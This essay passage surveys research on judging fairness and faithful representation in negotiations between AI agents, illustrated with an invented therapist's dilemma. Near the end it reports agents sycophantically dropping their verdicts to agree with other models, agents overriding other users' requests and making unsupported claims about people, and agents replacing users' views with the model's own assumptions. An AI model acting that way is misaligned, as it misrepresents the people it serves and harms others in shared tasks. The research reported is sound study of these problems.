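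A compromise can also be defined using only the parties' rankings. *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026), a paper in economic theory, argues that any theory of compromise has to compare one person's gains with another's. It scores a policy for each person by the share of possible policies that the person ranks no higher than that policy, and defines a compromise as the policy whose lower score is highest. If the therapist's four options count equally, V gets 3/4 from A and 2/4 from B, while N gets 2/4 and 3/4, so they tie. Adding the option of publishing the client's therapy file breaks the tie in N's favour, because N's lower score becomes 3/5 and V's becomes 2/5. Like rescaling, this method therefore depends on which options are on the list.

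Freedom from envy requires separate shares that the parties could swap. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and language models judge such shares. In one question, the participant is one of four pirates dividing ten items, which are worth $236 to the participant in total. The participant receives a trophy and a jacket, together worth $73. This share is *proportional* because it is worth at least a quarter of the total, or $59. It also meets a weaker standard, the *maximin share* of $55, which is the most the participant could guarantee by sorting the items into four piles and taking the least valuable one. Participants can check both standards if they know their own values, but to check for envy they would also have to see what each of the other pirates received.

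Han and colleagues gave several models the same questions that 150 people had answered. The models were stricter and were much less likely to call a share fair when it met only one of the weaker standards, while people judged some of those shares about equally fair. When participants could swap shares, the models almost never accepted a swap that helped another pirate but left them worse off, although some people did. Each model matched the answers of the people it was paired with only 55% to 67% of the time, so asking a model whether a split is fair is a poor substitute for asking people.

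Moral disputes seldom have shares to swap. The therapist will do one thing, and A and B both have to live with it.

Even when there are shares to divide, an even split can be wasteful. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* proposes a test in which two agents divide 100 units each of two goods. One agent values the first good at 2 points a unit and the second at 1, and the other has the opposite values. If they split both goods evenly, each gets 150 points. If each takes all of the good it prefers, each gets 200. Both divisions give equal gains and leave neither agent envious, so an evaluator needs a separate check for efficiency.

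A fairness score can also stay high while one party becomes worse off. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) uses records of about 80,000 games between language models to simulate a regulator who picks the market rules that score highest on fairness. In one example, two parties could choose among four models. Their expected payoffs were 0.49 and 0.50, and the fairness score was 1.00. The first party then released a fifth model. The regulator changed the rules to limit the damage this model would have done to fairness, and neither party used the model under the new rules. However, the expected payoffs changed to 0.52 and 0.46, so the second party lost 8% of its payoff while the fairness score fell by only 1%.

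### Which compromise do people prefer?

Moore and colleagues tested whether people prefer the compromise with the highest sum of benefits or the one with the highest product. Participants imagined that their local health department wanted feedback on three proposals, each affecting three equally large groups, and chose the "best compromise". The benefits were shorter waits, shorter journeys, cheaper visits or longer lives. In one scenario, one proposal would cut the cost of a visit by $1 for the first group and $101 for each of the others, while another would cut it by $51 for everyone. The first proposal has the higher sum (203 against 153), but the second has the higher product (132,651 against 10,201).

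The main set of scenarios used only the numbers 1, 51 and 101. Moore and colleagues drew 18 scenarios in which the two rules disagreed, presented each in four contexts, and collected three answers for each version, or 216 answers. They repeated this with four groups of participants. The first group saw only text. The second saw a chart in which the proposal with the highest sum covered the largest area, the third saw a chart in which the proposal with the highest product filled the largest volume, and the fourth saw both charts.

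With one of the charts, 165 of the 216 answers matched the product rule and 26 matched the sum rule. With text alone, 116 matched the product rule, 37 matched the sum rule, and the other 63 went to the third proposal, which matched neither. Random guessing would have given each proposal about 72 answers, so people were avoiding the proposal that matched the sum rule even without a chart.

Some of the text-only answers probably reflect confusion. Where the two rules agreed, participants who saw only text chose the proposal both rules favoured in just 56 of 132 answers, compared with 85 to 100 of 132 in the groups with charts. The participants were also a select group, since all lived in the United States and were among the 646 of 3,239 people who passed a qualifying test of chart reading.

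It is less clear that people favour the product itself. Moore and colleagues also tried a rule that takes the sum and subtracts a penalty for inequality. At two moderate settings of the penalty, this rule chose the same proposals as the product in every scenario they compared, so the answers don't show which rule people were following. People may simply dislike leaving one group with almost nothing. Researchers could test this by changing the starting point. If every group were already due to save $100, the savings would be $101, $201 and $201 under one proposal and $151 each under the other, and the product would favour the uneven proposal too. People who still chose the even one would not be following the product.

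GPT-4, the best of the models Moore and colleagues tested, followed the product even more strongly than people did. But on cases in the main set where the two rules agreed, it beat random guessing only when the prompt described how to calculate the product. It could do both calculations when asked, so it evidently was not using either to judge what a good compromise was. These models are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

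The two rules rarely disagreed when Moore and colleagues applied them to three existing datasets. In Value Kaleidoscope, which lists the values for and against everyday actions, they disagreed in 1,521 of 98,694 cases, or 1.5%. (A printed figure of 15% appears to have lost its decimal point.) They disagreed in 3 of 291 cases, or 1.0%, in a dataset of moral opinions from different demographic groups, and in 89 of 12,600, or 0.7%, in a dataset on which people a driverless car should save. One disagreement concerned a man who sends flowers to his friend's girlfriend in the friend's name, hoping to help the couple reconcile. The action was rejected under the sum rule but favored under the product rule. These rates depend heavily on how opinions are turned into numbers. When Moore and colleagues drew the benefits at random from 1 to 101, the rules disagreed 17% of the time.

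No independent replication seems to have appeared. *Perceptions of Compromise*, a conference paper on the same question, is by the same three researchers.

### Is a popular compromise a fair one?

Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On dividing justly*, compared utilitarian, maximin and bargaining rules with people's ethical judgements because they held that a theory of distributive justice has to fit moral intuitions. This view has some merit, since philosophers who defend one rule over another usually appeal to their own intuitions about a few cases. Moore and colleagues instead asked many people about randomly drawn cases.

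But they asked for the best *compromise*. Someone could choose the even proposal because the word suggests that nobody should be left out, while believing that the proposal with the larger total would do more good. The scenarios also concerned benefits that everyone wants. Nobody had to help bring about something they thought was wrong, whereas both agents in the therapist's dilemma may have to.

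Intuitions about bargaining are another reason for caution, because they tend to favour the stronger side. In one scenario from *Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power* (Le Pargneux and Cushman, 2025), Frank has dropped his wedding ring down a well and Sam has dropped a cheap watch. One of them has to climb down and get muddy while the other holds the rope. Frank has more to lose, so his bargaining position is weaker. Across five experiments, the 3,025 participants thought it less appropriate for the weaker party than for the stronger one to refuse the unpleasant job or ask the other to do it.

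Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman (2025) asked people for the "morally best" way to split a fixed amount of money (*How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*). When the two parties had to reach an agreement, people overwhelmingly favoured the advantaged party, and models from bargaining theory predicted their answers precisely. When the money was a donation, people favoured equality or the disadvantaged party instead. *Hard bargains and even splits*, a preprint, reports the same reversal among 6,304 people in nine countries.

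A prisoner who is desperate for a deal is in Frank's position. If these intuitions are evidence of what is fair, it may be fair for the prisoner to get worse terms because of that desperation. *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism* (Mullen and Bauman, 2026) argues against theories of this kind that we also have to ask whether the existing distribution of resources and power is just. A contractualist could reply that people are right to apply different standards to bargains and gifts. But then an evaluator has to decide whether a negotiation over a confession is more like a sale or a gift, and a survey about splitting money does not answer that question.

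Surveys like these are better evidence of what bystanders will accept than of what is fair, unless fairness depends on a community's attitudes. They are still useful, because a deal that most outsiders consider lopsided will be hard to defend in public.

### Proposals that never reach a vote

Whether negotiators treat each other fairly also depends on who decides what they vote on. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had a language model play three representatives, each told to get the best payoff for its own group. One representative chose a single plan for the vote, and if the plan failed, every group got its fallback.

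GPT-4.1 played 12 games in which the groups' interests conflicted. In each, exactly one of the eight plans would have benefited all three groups. Ali ran every game with and without the representatives' messages on display, which produced 24 votes under majority rule and 24 under unanimity. Majority rule passed 15 of the 24 offers, and each left one group worse off than under its fallback. Unanimity prevented this harm but passed only two offers, both of which benefited everyone. In the other 22 votes, all three groups had to settle for the fallback even though a plan that was better for all of them was available. With only 12 games, the exact rates are uncertain.

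A separate experiment helps explain how good plans get lost. Another model, Qwen3-Next-80B, played 60 games with four plans each, all under unanimity. Before the proposer made its offer, the representative whose group would lose from the proposer's favourite plan could publicly request a different one. These were the payoffs in one game:

| Plan | Proposer | Requesting party | Third party | Total | Lowest payoff |
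|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 51 | 58 | 60 | 169 | 51 |
| Offered | 77 | 33 | 71 | 181 | 33 |
| Other compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 154 | 47 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 125 | 41 |

The requesting party voted against the offered plan, which would have left it 9 points below its fallback. The other two voted in favour, but the one vote against was enough to block the plan, so everyone got the fallback. The proposer ended up with 41 points, when it could have offered a plan that gave it 51 or 57 and was better than the fallback for everyone. Under majority rule, the same three votes would have passed the harmful plan.

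The offered plan has the highest total payoff. It also has the highest product of payoffs, at 180,411 against 177,480 for the requested plan, if the evaluator mistakenly multiplies the payoffs without first subtracting the fallbacks. When we multiply the gains over the fallback instead, the requested plan ranks first with 10 × 16 × 18 = 2,880, and the other compromise gets 640. The offered plan drops out because one of its gains is negative. The requested plan also ranks first when we compare the plans by their lowest payoff.

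The missed agreements were due to what the proposers offered, although the votes alone would suggest that the requesting party was the obstacle, since it cast the only vote against. The record of requests shows that in all 60 games it had already asked for a plan that would have made everyone better off, yet only 6 games ended in such a deal. When Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain under each plan, the number rose to 31. Picking plans at random would have done about as well, since two of the four plans benefited everyone. Across both versions, the representatives approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the requesting party vetoed all 83 that would have harmed it.

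An evaluator should therefore record every proposal, who made it, and who decided whether it reached a vote. Suppose B asks for V with a 30-day deadline, but A, who controls the ballot, puts only silence to a vote. B votes no, and a table of votes shows B blocking an agreement. A moral dispute has no payoff table to show that B's request was the better plan, but the evaluator can ask each agent afterwards, in private, whether it would have accepted each proposal that never reached a vote. Ali's games had known payoffs and a short list of plans, but in open conversation it may be harder to tell one proposal from the next.

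### People who have no seat

A unanimity rule protects only those who have a vote, and in the therapist's dilemma neither the client nor the prisoner has one. B represents the value of justice for the prisoner, which may not match what the prisoner wants. Suppose one version of V gives the client 30 days to come forward and another gives five years. If B is instructed only that the prisoner should eventually go free, B may score the two versions equally, and A may too. Every fairness score calculated from their scores would then be the same for both versions, although the second could keep the prisoner in jail for five more years.

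The formula for protecting the worst-off applies only to the negotiator with the lower score, so it does not necessarily help the prisoner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* points out that Rawls's principle applies to primary goods, not utilities. Primary goods are things that people need whatever their aims, such as basic liberties and income. By that measure, the prisoner is almost certainly the worst-off person in this story.

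Some of those affected by an agreement, such as animals and future generations, could never negotiate it. Lloyd argues in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* (2026) that a theory based on agreement cannot easily explain people's moral judgements about these groups. Language models can still be assigned to speak for them, and an obvious remedy for the prisoner's absence is to add an agent for every person affected.

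So it matters who is represented in the negotiation. Suppose a third agent speaks for the prisoner and has the same scores and fallback as B. R (reporting the client) now has the highest sum, with 20 points against 18 for N and 17 for V. V and N tie on the product of gains, at 16 each, and V still has the highest minimum score. If we then add a fourth agent for the client, with the same scores as A, V wins again under all three rules. The victim of the original crime and the therapist's other clients could also ask to be represented, and whoever decides on these requests strongly influences which option counts as fair under the formulas.

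An evaluator could avoid counting seats by setting a minimum protection for absent people, such as a limit on how much longer the prisoner may have to wait. Like a ban on rotten compromises, this has the weakness that people have to agree on the minimum.

### When one side has the weaker claim

Suppose a thief steals $100, the owner demands it back, and they settle on $50 each. Now suppose two friends find $100 together and split it the same way. If nobody gets anything without a deal, the numbers in the two cases are identical. In both, the two people gain and concede equal amounts, neither prefers the other's share, and no other split would increase the product of their gains or the smaller of the two gains. A formula that uses only these numbers must rate both splits as perfectly fair, even though one lets a thief keep half the money.

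The formulas treat the parties as interchangeable by design. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) compares the average, the lowest score, the Nash product and other rules against four requirements. One is symmetry, meaning that swapping the parties should make no difference, and every rule compared satisfies it. Symmetry is reasonable if the parties' claims are equally good, and some definitions state this condition. *Game-theoretic LLM* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which builds a check for envy into its negotiating agents, defines freedom from envy for people "with equal rights". Han and colleagues likewise set aside standards based on need or merit.

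One could try to represent the owner's better claim through the fallback. If the owner could sue and recover $80 after costs, only $20 would be left to bargain over, and equal gains would give the owner $90 and the thief $10. But an owner who can't afford a lawyer would be back to $50 with the same right to the money, because the fallback depends on what people can enforce, which may be quite different from what they deserve.

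Other standards allow for unequal claims directly. Bar-Hillel and Yaari (1992), in *Judgments of Distributive Justice*, discuss the proportionality rule, under which the ratio of two people's shares should match the ratio of their claims. Tesfatsion (1985), in *Fair Division with Uncertain Needs and Tastes*, analyses a rule that first meets everyone's needs and then divides the remainder equally. Suppose two people are dividing 12 loaves, and one needs 6 while the other needs 2. An equal split gives them 6 each. If their claims are measured by need, proportionality gives them 9 and 3. Meeting needs first leaves 4 loaves to split equally, so they get 8 and 4.

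We can count loaves, but much of the disagreement between A and B is about how strong the prisoner's claim is compared with the client's. An evaluator who doesn't want to settle this can work out how much stronger one claim would have to be to change the result. One way to give B's claim more weight is to raise B's gain to a power w before multiplying the two gains. V's product is then 4 × 2^w and N's is 1 × 4^w, and these are equal when w is 2. On the invented scores, V is fairer than N unless B's claim counts for more than twice as much as A's.

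If one side's claim is strong enough, a fair compromise may not have to benefit both sides. The owner should get the stolen money back even if this leaves the thief with nothing, and nobody would call that unfair just because the thief ends up worse off. Someone who sees the prisoner's claim the same way would choose R. The product excludes R whatever the weight, because R leaves A below its fallback.

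## Would the people the agents represent accept the agreement?

Fairness formulas depend on scores that somebody has to assign. When the agents represent real people, an evaluator can also ask those people what they think of the deal. Suppose agent A now speaks for the therapist's client and agent B for the prisoner, and both people can answer questions. *Principal satisfaction* means how well an agreement suits the people the agents represent. An evaluator can measure it in at least four ways, which can give different results for the same deal.

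| Measure | What the evaluator asks the prisoner | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Rating afterwards | How satisfied are you with this deal, from 1 to 7? | The prisoner is content, given what they know about the deal |
| Match with an earlier ranking | Before the talks start, how do you rank the options? | The agent knew what the prisoner wanted |
| Ratification | Do you accept this deal, or do you refuse it and take your fallback? | The prisoner expects the deal to be better than the fallback |
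| Endorsement after hearing the other side | Now that you have heard the client's case, what do you think of the deal? | The prisoner's view takes account of the main objections |

### Ratings after the fact

Project Deal, the office market in which Claude agents haggled over employees' belongings, tested whether people notice when an agent has served them less well. Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people and goods. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants saw the results of all four runs and filled in a survey before they learned which run would count.

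People represented by Opus, the stronger model, completed about two more deals on average than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. But people rated Opus's deals only 0.22 points higher on a 7-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The survey also asked them to rank the four bundles of things they had bought and sold. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 the Haiku run.

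The survey gives less support than it seems to for Anthropic's conclusion that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer their Opus run for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the survey could have missed a fairly strong tendency to notice. The nearly identical fairness ratings don't settle the matter either, because the ends of the scale meant "unfair to one party" and "unfair to the other". Deals that were unfair in opposite directions would cancel out and leave an average near the middle.

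However, these participants could compare four outcomes side by side. Someone who uses an agent in real life sees only one, so they would find it even harder to tell that a better agent would have got more. In the therapist's dilemma, the prisoner might rate voluntary disclosure (V) 6 out of 7 because they had expected nothing, without knowing that the client would also have accepted a notice to the authorities through a lawyer (N).

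A person who prefers the cheaper deal isn't necessarily making a mistake, though. One participant told Claude that it was "important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". An agent that got an extra $3 from a colleague would have served this person badly, and the only way to find that out would be to ask them.

People's ratings of a deal also reflect their experience of getting it. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) discusses an experiment by Kehang Zhu and colleagues with more than 200 people. Participants preferred an AI adviser that left them in control, but they got better outcomes when an AI negotiated in their place.

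### Rankings given in advance

An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by asking people what they want before the agents start. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) did this in a second market, open to employees in six offices. Each participant brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched books, haggled and made swaps on an open trading floor. The aim was for everyone to go home with a book they would enjoy. Each participant also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared this ranking with the agent's ranking of the same books.

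The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so an agent typically put about 27 in the right order, while a random ranking would get 22 or 23 right. This may be surprisingly good for such a short conversation, as Anthropic says, but the agents still got nearly two in five pairs wrong.

This measure helps explain why the market fell short. The agents traded well, and the losses came mostly from what they didn't know about their participants. A survey about the books people took home could not have shown whether poor results came from bad trading or bad information.

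Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected an agent's negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. Project Deal had a similar result. Sellers who had asked their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the difference was about $1 and could have been chance. Buyers who had asked for aggressive bargaining did not pay less. If the same is true of moral disputes, a prisoner with a weaker model could not make up for it by telling the agent to hold firm.

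The percentage of matching pairs can mislead because it counts all pairs equally. On the invented scores, the prisoner ranks reporting the client (R) first, then N, then V, then silence (S). An agent whose only mistake is putting V above N matches the prisoner on five of six pairs, or 83%. An agent whose only mistake is putting R last matches on three, or 50%. But the client would never agree to R, which is worse for the client than deadlock. The realistic choice is between V and N, and only the second agent ranks those two correctly. An evaluator should therefore give more weight to pairs of options that the other side might accept.

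A perfect match shows only that the agent knew what its principal wanted. It could still give in to the other side at once.

### Giving people a veto

Unlike Project Deal, Yang and Nyarko's experiment gave both sides a veto, though over a proposal from a neutral AI. They recruited 344 people in the United States, who negotiated the sale of a web domain themselves, in pairs, by text. The seller was a geography teacher who had bought the domain by mistake, and the buyer owned a small business.

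In one group, the first agreement was final. In the other, GPT-4.1 then interviewed each person privately about what they wanted and used both interviews to write a replacement agreement. The replacement took effect only if both people accepted it, and otherwise the first agreement stood.

The negotiation scholar Howard Raiffa proposed this procedure in 1985 and called it a *post-settlement settlement*. It gives people a reason to be more open. A buyer who needs the domain for a launch next week will hide this while negotiating the price, because the seller could hold out for more. Once they have a deal that stands unless both agree to change it, the buyer can safely mention the deadline. If the seller also wants a quick sale, both gain from an early closing date.

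Both people accepted the replacement in 65 of 75 pairs. In nine pairs only one accepted, and in one pair neither did. Average satisfaction with the final agreement was 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 in the group without the AI, and people also rated their agreements as fairer (5.55 against 4.84). Older software for the same purpose did much worse. On one system, Inspire, only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal improved it. Inspire users couldn't revise the preferences they had entered before negotiating, even if they had changed their minds. In another older system, people had to reopen the bargaining to improve their deal, and said this revived the unpleasant part of it.

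Yang and Nyarko conclude from the high acceptance rate that the AI routinely found replacement deals that left at least one person better off and neither worse off. This follows if people understood the terms and knew their own interests. But the price people had fought over stayed the same in 73 of 75 pairs. The replacements added other terms, such as the date of payment and who would handle the transfer. Only 12 of the 75 original deals contained any such terms. People have little reason to refuse a deal that keeps the price they agreed to and adds sensible terms.

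Participants were told they could earn a bonus of up to $3, as much as the base payment, depending on how good the whole agreement was, "including price and other terms". Some may also have accepted extra terms because they expected them to raise the bonus. Yang and Nyarko point out that the comparison group had no interview or second offer, so some of the gain in satisfaction may come from the attention people received or from the offer's "win-win" framing. The deals were also never carried out.

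A veto still provides information that a rating doesn't, because a person who accepts gives up a definite alternative. How much acceptance shows depends on that alternative. The buyers and sellers could fall back on a deal they had already chosen, but a prisoner with no other hope of release might accept a version of V that gives the client five years to come forward, or perhaps even ten. The prisoner's acceptance would show only that the deal is better than staying in prison indefinitely. A refusal would be more informative, because it would mean that even a desperate person found the terms unacceptable.

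For this reason, an evaluator who reports how many principals ratified a deal should also report what would have happened if they had refused.

### Hearing the other side

People can accept a deal without understanding what others lose by it, so an evaluator might want to know whether they would still endorse it after hearing the other side's case.

The best-known experiment in this area is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues published in 2024. It mediates between people instead of representing them. Participants write their opinions on a question, and a language model drafts several possible group statements. A second model, called a reward model, predicts how strongly the participants would endorse each draft. The participants then criticise the group's statement, and the system revises it.

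According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56% of participants in a large study in the United Kingdom preferred the machine's statements to those by human mediators. The machine's statements included dissenting views instead of simply following the majority. The experiment also moved groups towards agreement.

That 56% is a modest majority, and it measures which statement people liked better. Someone can prefer one of two drafts and accept neither. The system also assumes that participants already know the issue. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the system "does not inform participants". A person who had never thought about why therapists keep secrets could endorse or reject a statement without learning the reasons. The critiques expose people to some disagreement, but this falls short of having each side hear the other's best case.

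Later critics objected to the system's aim as well as its methods. Volpe argued in 2025 that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in discussion, and that Habermas never said deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. Palomo Hernández, also in 2025, argued that the choices of what to optimise, which data to train on and how to combine opinions each build in a view of what deliberation is for. Oleart and Palomo Hernández objected that treating disagreement as a technical problem takes the politics out of it and bypasses the organisations that normally stand between citizens and decisions.

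A system that searches for whatever people will endorse may also settle on something vague. The client and the prisoner would probably both support "We should respect both confidentiality and justice", but the therapist still wouldn't know what to do. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) found some evidence of this problem when they compared ten ways of turning a set of opinions into one statement. Two judge models scored the statements for how well they represented the participants and how useful they would be to a policymaker, and no method came first on both.

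Defenders can reply that the machine is meant to produce less than full agreement. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes the machine's goal as finding common ground, meaning claims that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing them deeply. Such claims can clarify what people still disagree about before they vote or negotiate. This goal seems reasonable, but an evaluator then can't treat endorsement of a group statement as consent to a settlement. The client and the prisoner might both endorse a fair description of their dispute and still refuse every way of resolving it.

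In a more direct test, the evaluator asks the prisoner to accept or refuse V, presents the client's case in a form the client has approved, and then asks again. The evaluator does the same with the client, presenting the prisoner's case in a form the prisoner has approved. If both accept V each time, their acceptance probably doesn't depend on ignorance of what the other stands to lose.

A changed answer is harder to interpret. The prisoner may have learned something important, such as that the client would be in danger if the confession became public. Or the prisoner may have felt sorry for the client, wanted to please the evaluator, or been talked out of a strong claim by a persuasive language model. An evaluator should at least keep both answers and ask what changed the prisoner's mind.

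### Why moral questions are harder than books

People are usually the best judges of what they like to read, but they may have no opinion about whether a therapist should break a confidence, or may have one they would give up after thinking about it for an hour.

An agent that represents someone without a settled view still has to express one, and that view may come from the underlying model. Habermolt, a public platform from Low and colleagues, illustrates how this can happen. Each user's agent interviews the user and keeps a written memory of their views. It can then join debates while the user is away, writing an opinion on their behalf and ranking the statements that other agents propose. Users can also send their agent into a particular debate, and the agent then interviews them about the topic first.

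Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each debate were, using the same kind of score that Reza used for debating agents. Similarity averaged 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote from memory and 0.649 for those that followed an interview on the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions from memory began with the same four words. Agents with longer profiles of their users did not write more distinctive opinions, and if anything theirs were slightly more alike. Agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, wrote opinions about as uniform as those from the platform's own agents.

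These figures don't prove that the agents misrepresented anyone, since people may really agree. The topic interviews also yielded only 33 opinions, and people who sit through an interview on a topic may hold more unusual views about it. But Low and colleagues think the pattern suggests that the model is replacing what it knows about the user with its own assumptions. A rating afterwards could easily miss this, because someone who had no view may read a fluent paragraph written in their name, find nothing wrong with it and adopt it.

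People also change their minds for good reasons. Suppose the client ranks silence first and then learns that the prisoner has a young child who is about to go into care. The client might come to prefer V. An agent that agreed to V after hearing about the child would score badly against the client's earlier ranking, even though it did what the client would now want. But agents can't be free to decide that their principals would have changed their minds, because they could then justify any concession that way.

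Habermolt deals with this by letting users edit their agent's memory, opinions and rankings at any time, and then recalculating the result. Every week, it also emails each user one of their agent's recent actions to review. A judge model compares recent actions with the agent's memory and picks the one that seems most likely to misrepresent the user. This can catch an agent that departs from its memory, but not errors in the memory itself. If a user never opens the email, the agent's opinion stays in the debate, and an evaluator shouldn't count the user's silence as approval.

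Unlike a book swap, an ethical agreement can delight the principals and wrong someone else. Suppose the agents represent the client and the therapist, and agree that the therapist will say nothing. Both principals might rate the deal 7 out of 7. It might also match the rankings they gave beforehand, and they might ratify it and stand by it after hearing each other out. The prisoner, whom nobody asked, would stay in prison. An agreement can therefore score perfectly on all four measures and still be terrible, so the evaluator needs some other way to protect people left out of the negotiation.

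### Loyal agents and bad deals

Whether an agent represented its principal is a separate question from whether the agents reached a good agreement. The answers can differ, as they do in the invented scores.

In one negotiation, both agents understand their principals perfectly and represent them accurately. The client's agent insists on V, the prisoner's agent insists on N, and they run out of time, so each principal gets the fallback of 3. Both principals would have been better off with either V (7 for the client and 5 for the prisoner) or N (4 and 7).

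In another negotiation, the prisoner's agent has the prisoner's preferences wrong and ranks V above N. The client's agent proposes V, and the prisoner's agent accepts at once. V is the best option under all three welfare formulas, but the prisoner gets 5 points instead of the 7 that N would have given, and neither agent proposed N.

Ratings after the fact would probably favour the second pair of agents, because both principals in the first negotiation would be unhappy with the deadlock, while the prisoner in the second might be pleased with V. To tell the cases apart, an evaluator can compare each agent's private ranking with its principal's, and ask the principals whether they would both have preferred some other deal to the one they got. In the first negotiation, the agents' rankings match their principals', but both principals would have preferred another deal. In the second, the prisoner's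 agent has a different ranking from the prisoner's, but there is no deal that both principals would have preferred to V, because the client prefers V to N.

Some definitions of good representation combine the two questions. Low and colleagues discuss work by Jarrett and colleagues (2025), who require an agent to reach the same collective outcome that its principal would have reached in person. Researchers can test this requirement, at least where the principal can also take part. But if the prisoner would have given in to pressure and accepted a five-year wait, an agent that did the same would count as a faithful representative, even though the prisoner might have wanted an agent precisely to avoid this.

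Some evidence suggests that giving everyone their own agent can make the joint result worse. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four simulated settings where several users had to share something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four, groups did worse with a separate agent for each user than with one agent for everybody. Excessive loyalty may explain some of this, since agents sometimes overrode other users' requests. But the agents also made unsupported claims about other people, and larger teams tended to stall.

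The remedies that Paliskara and colleagues tried were mostly organisational. Appointing a team leader and stating the priorities clearly helped with a shared budget, and stopping agents from ordering until they had read their messages helped with group orders. Neither remedy required anyone to change what they wanted, so at least some of the poor results were failures of coordination.

A single agent representing everyone may work well for ordering food. In the therapist's dilemma, it would have to decide how much the client's secret matters compared with the prisoner's freedom, and neither person would have an advocate to object if it weighed them wrongly. Yang and Nyarko's procedure avoids part of this problem because both people keep a veto, but it starts from a deal they have already made.

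Lawyers have long had to press a client's case while respecting the other side. Anthropic has been asking law firms how they do it, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed in the Swedish article *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026). This balance matters when developers use satisfaction scores to train agents. If they train agents only to please their own principals, the client's agent will do best by getting the client complete silence, and the prisoner's low rating will count only against the prisoner's agent.

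## Did the agents keep their positions, and should they have?

An agent can fail its principal by giving way too easily or spoil a good agreement by refusing to listen. *Position stability* is how much an agent's position, stated openly or reported in private, stays the same through a negotiation. Its simplest measure is the *change-of-verdict rate*, the share of cases in which an agent abandons the verdict it gave in the first round.

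Suppose agent A starts the therapist's negotiation arguing for silence (S) and ends up supporting voluntary disclosure (V). Agent B may have pointed out something A had overlooked, for example that a lawyer could protect the client during a confession. Or A may have given in because B kept repeating its demand. If A never moves, it may be standing by a principle or ignoring everything B writes. In either case, the change-of-verdict rate can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

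A may also accept V as a compromise while still thinking that silence would be better. An evaluator should therefore record both the deal each agent accepts and how it ranks the options. Negotiators have to be flexible about the deal, but a change in the ranking needs an explanation.

One possible explanation is sycophancy. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) define sycophancy between agents as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's assigned task. They measure its effects by counting how many debates that begin with a disagreement, and with at least one agent right, don't end with every agent right. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) similarly counts an agent as conforming when it drops a correct answer for the majority's wrong one. Neither measure works for the therapist's dilemma, because there is no agreed right answer that A should have kept.

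### A thousand everyday disputes

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, ran more than 30,000 debates on questions of this kind. They used the 1,000 posts that most divided commenters in a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The main experiments used GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model had to blame the poster, the other party, both or neither, or say that it needed more information.

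In the simultaneous version, two models gave their verdicts and reasons without seeing each other's. If they disagreed, each read the other's response and answered again, for up to four rounds. According to the prompt, consensus was desirable, but finding the correct verdict mattered most.

| Pair | Changed its verdict | Changed its verdict | Never agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | Claude: 28.2% | GPT-4.1: 3.1% | 9.4% |
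| Claude and Gemini | Claude: 34.1% | Gemini: 33.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | GPT-4.1: 0.6% | Gemini: 41.2% | 17.4% |

These rates cover all 1,000 dilemmas, including the half or more on which the two models agreed from the start and so had no reason to change their verdicts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini initially disagreed on 464 dilemmas and later reached agreement on 290 of them. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six debates, so Gemini must have switched to GPT-4.1's verdict in at least 284, or 61% of the dilemmas on which they initially disagreed.

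GPT-4.1 therefore had a large influence on the outcomes. It blamed the other party in 79% to 85% of its first verdicts, compared with 51% to 56% for the other two models, and the final verdicts in its debates closely resembled its first ones. Its positions may have been stable because it has a strong default verdict, rather than because it thought carefully about each case.

The pattern reversed when the models spoke in turn. When Claude went first, GPT-4.1 read Claude's verdict before giving its own, and nearly 90% of the debates ended in the first round. When GPT-4.1 went first, about 40% did. The two models had agreed in the first round on 66% of dilemmas when neither could see the other's verdict. GPT-4.1 apparently often adopted Claude's verdict, while Claude was, if anything, less likely to agree after reading GPT-4.1's.

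A change-of-verdict rate can miss this kind of influence. An agent that copies the previous speaker in its first message and then keeps that verdict counts as perfectly stable.

### Inertia and conformity

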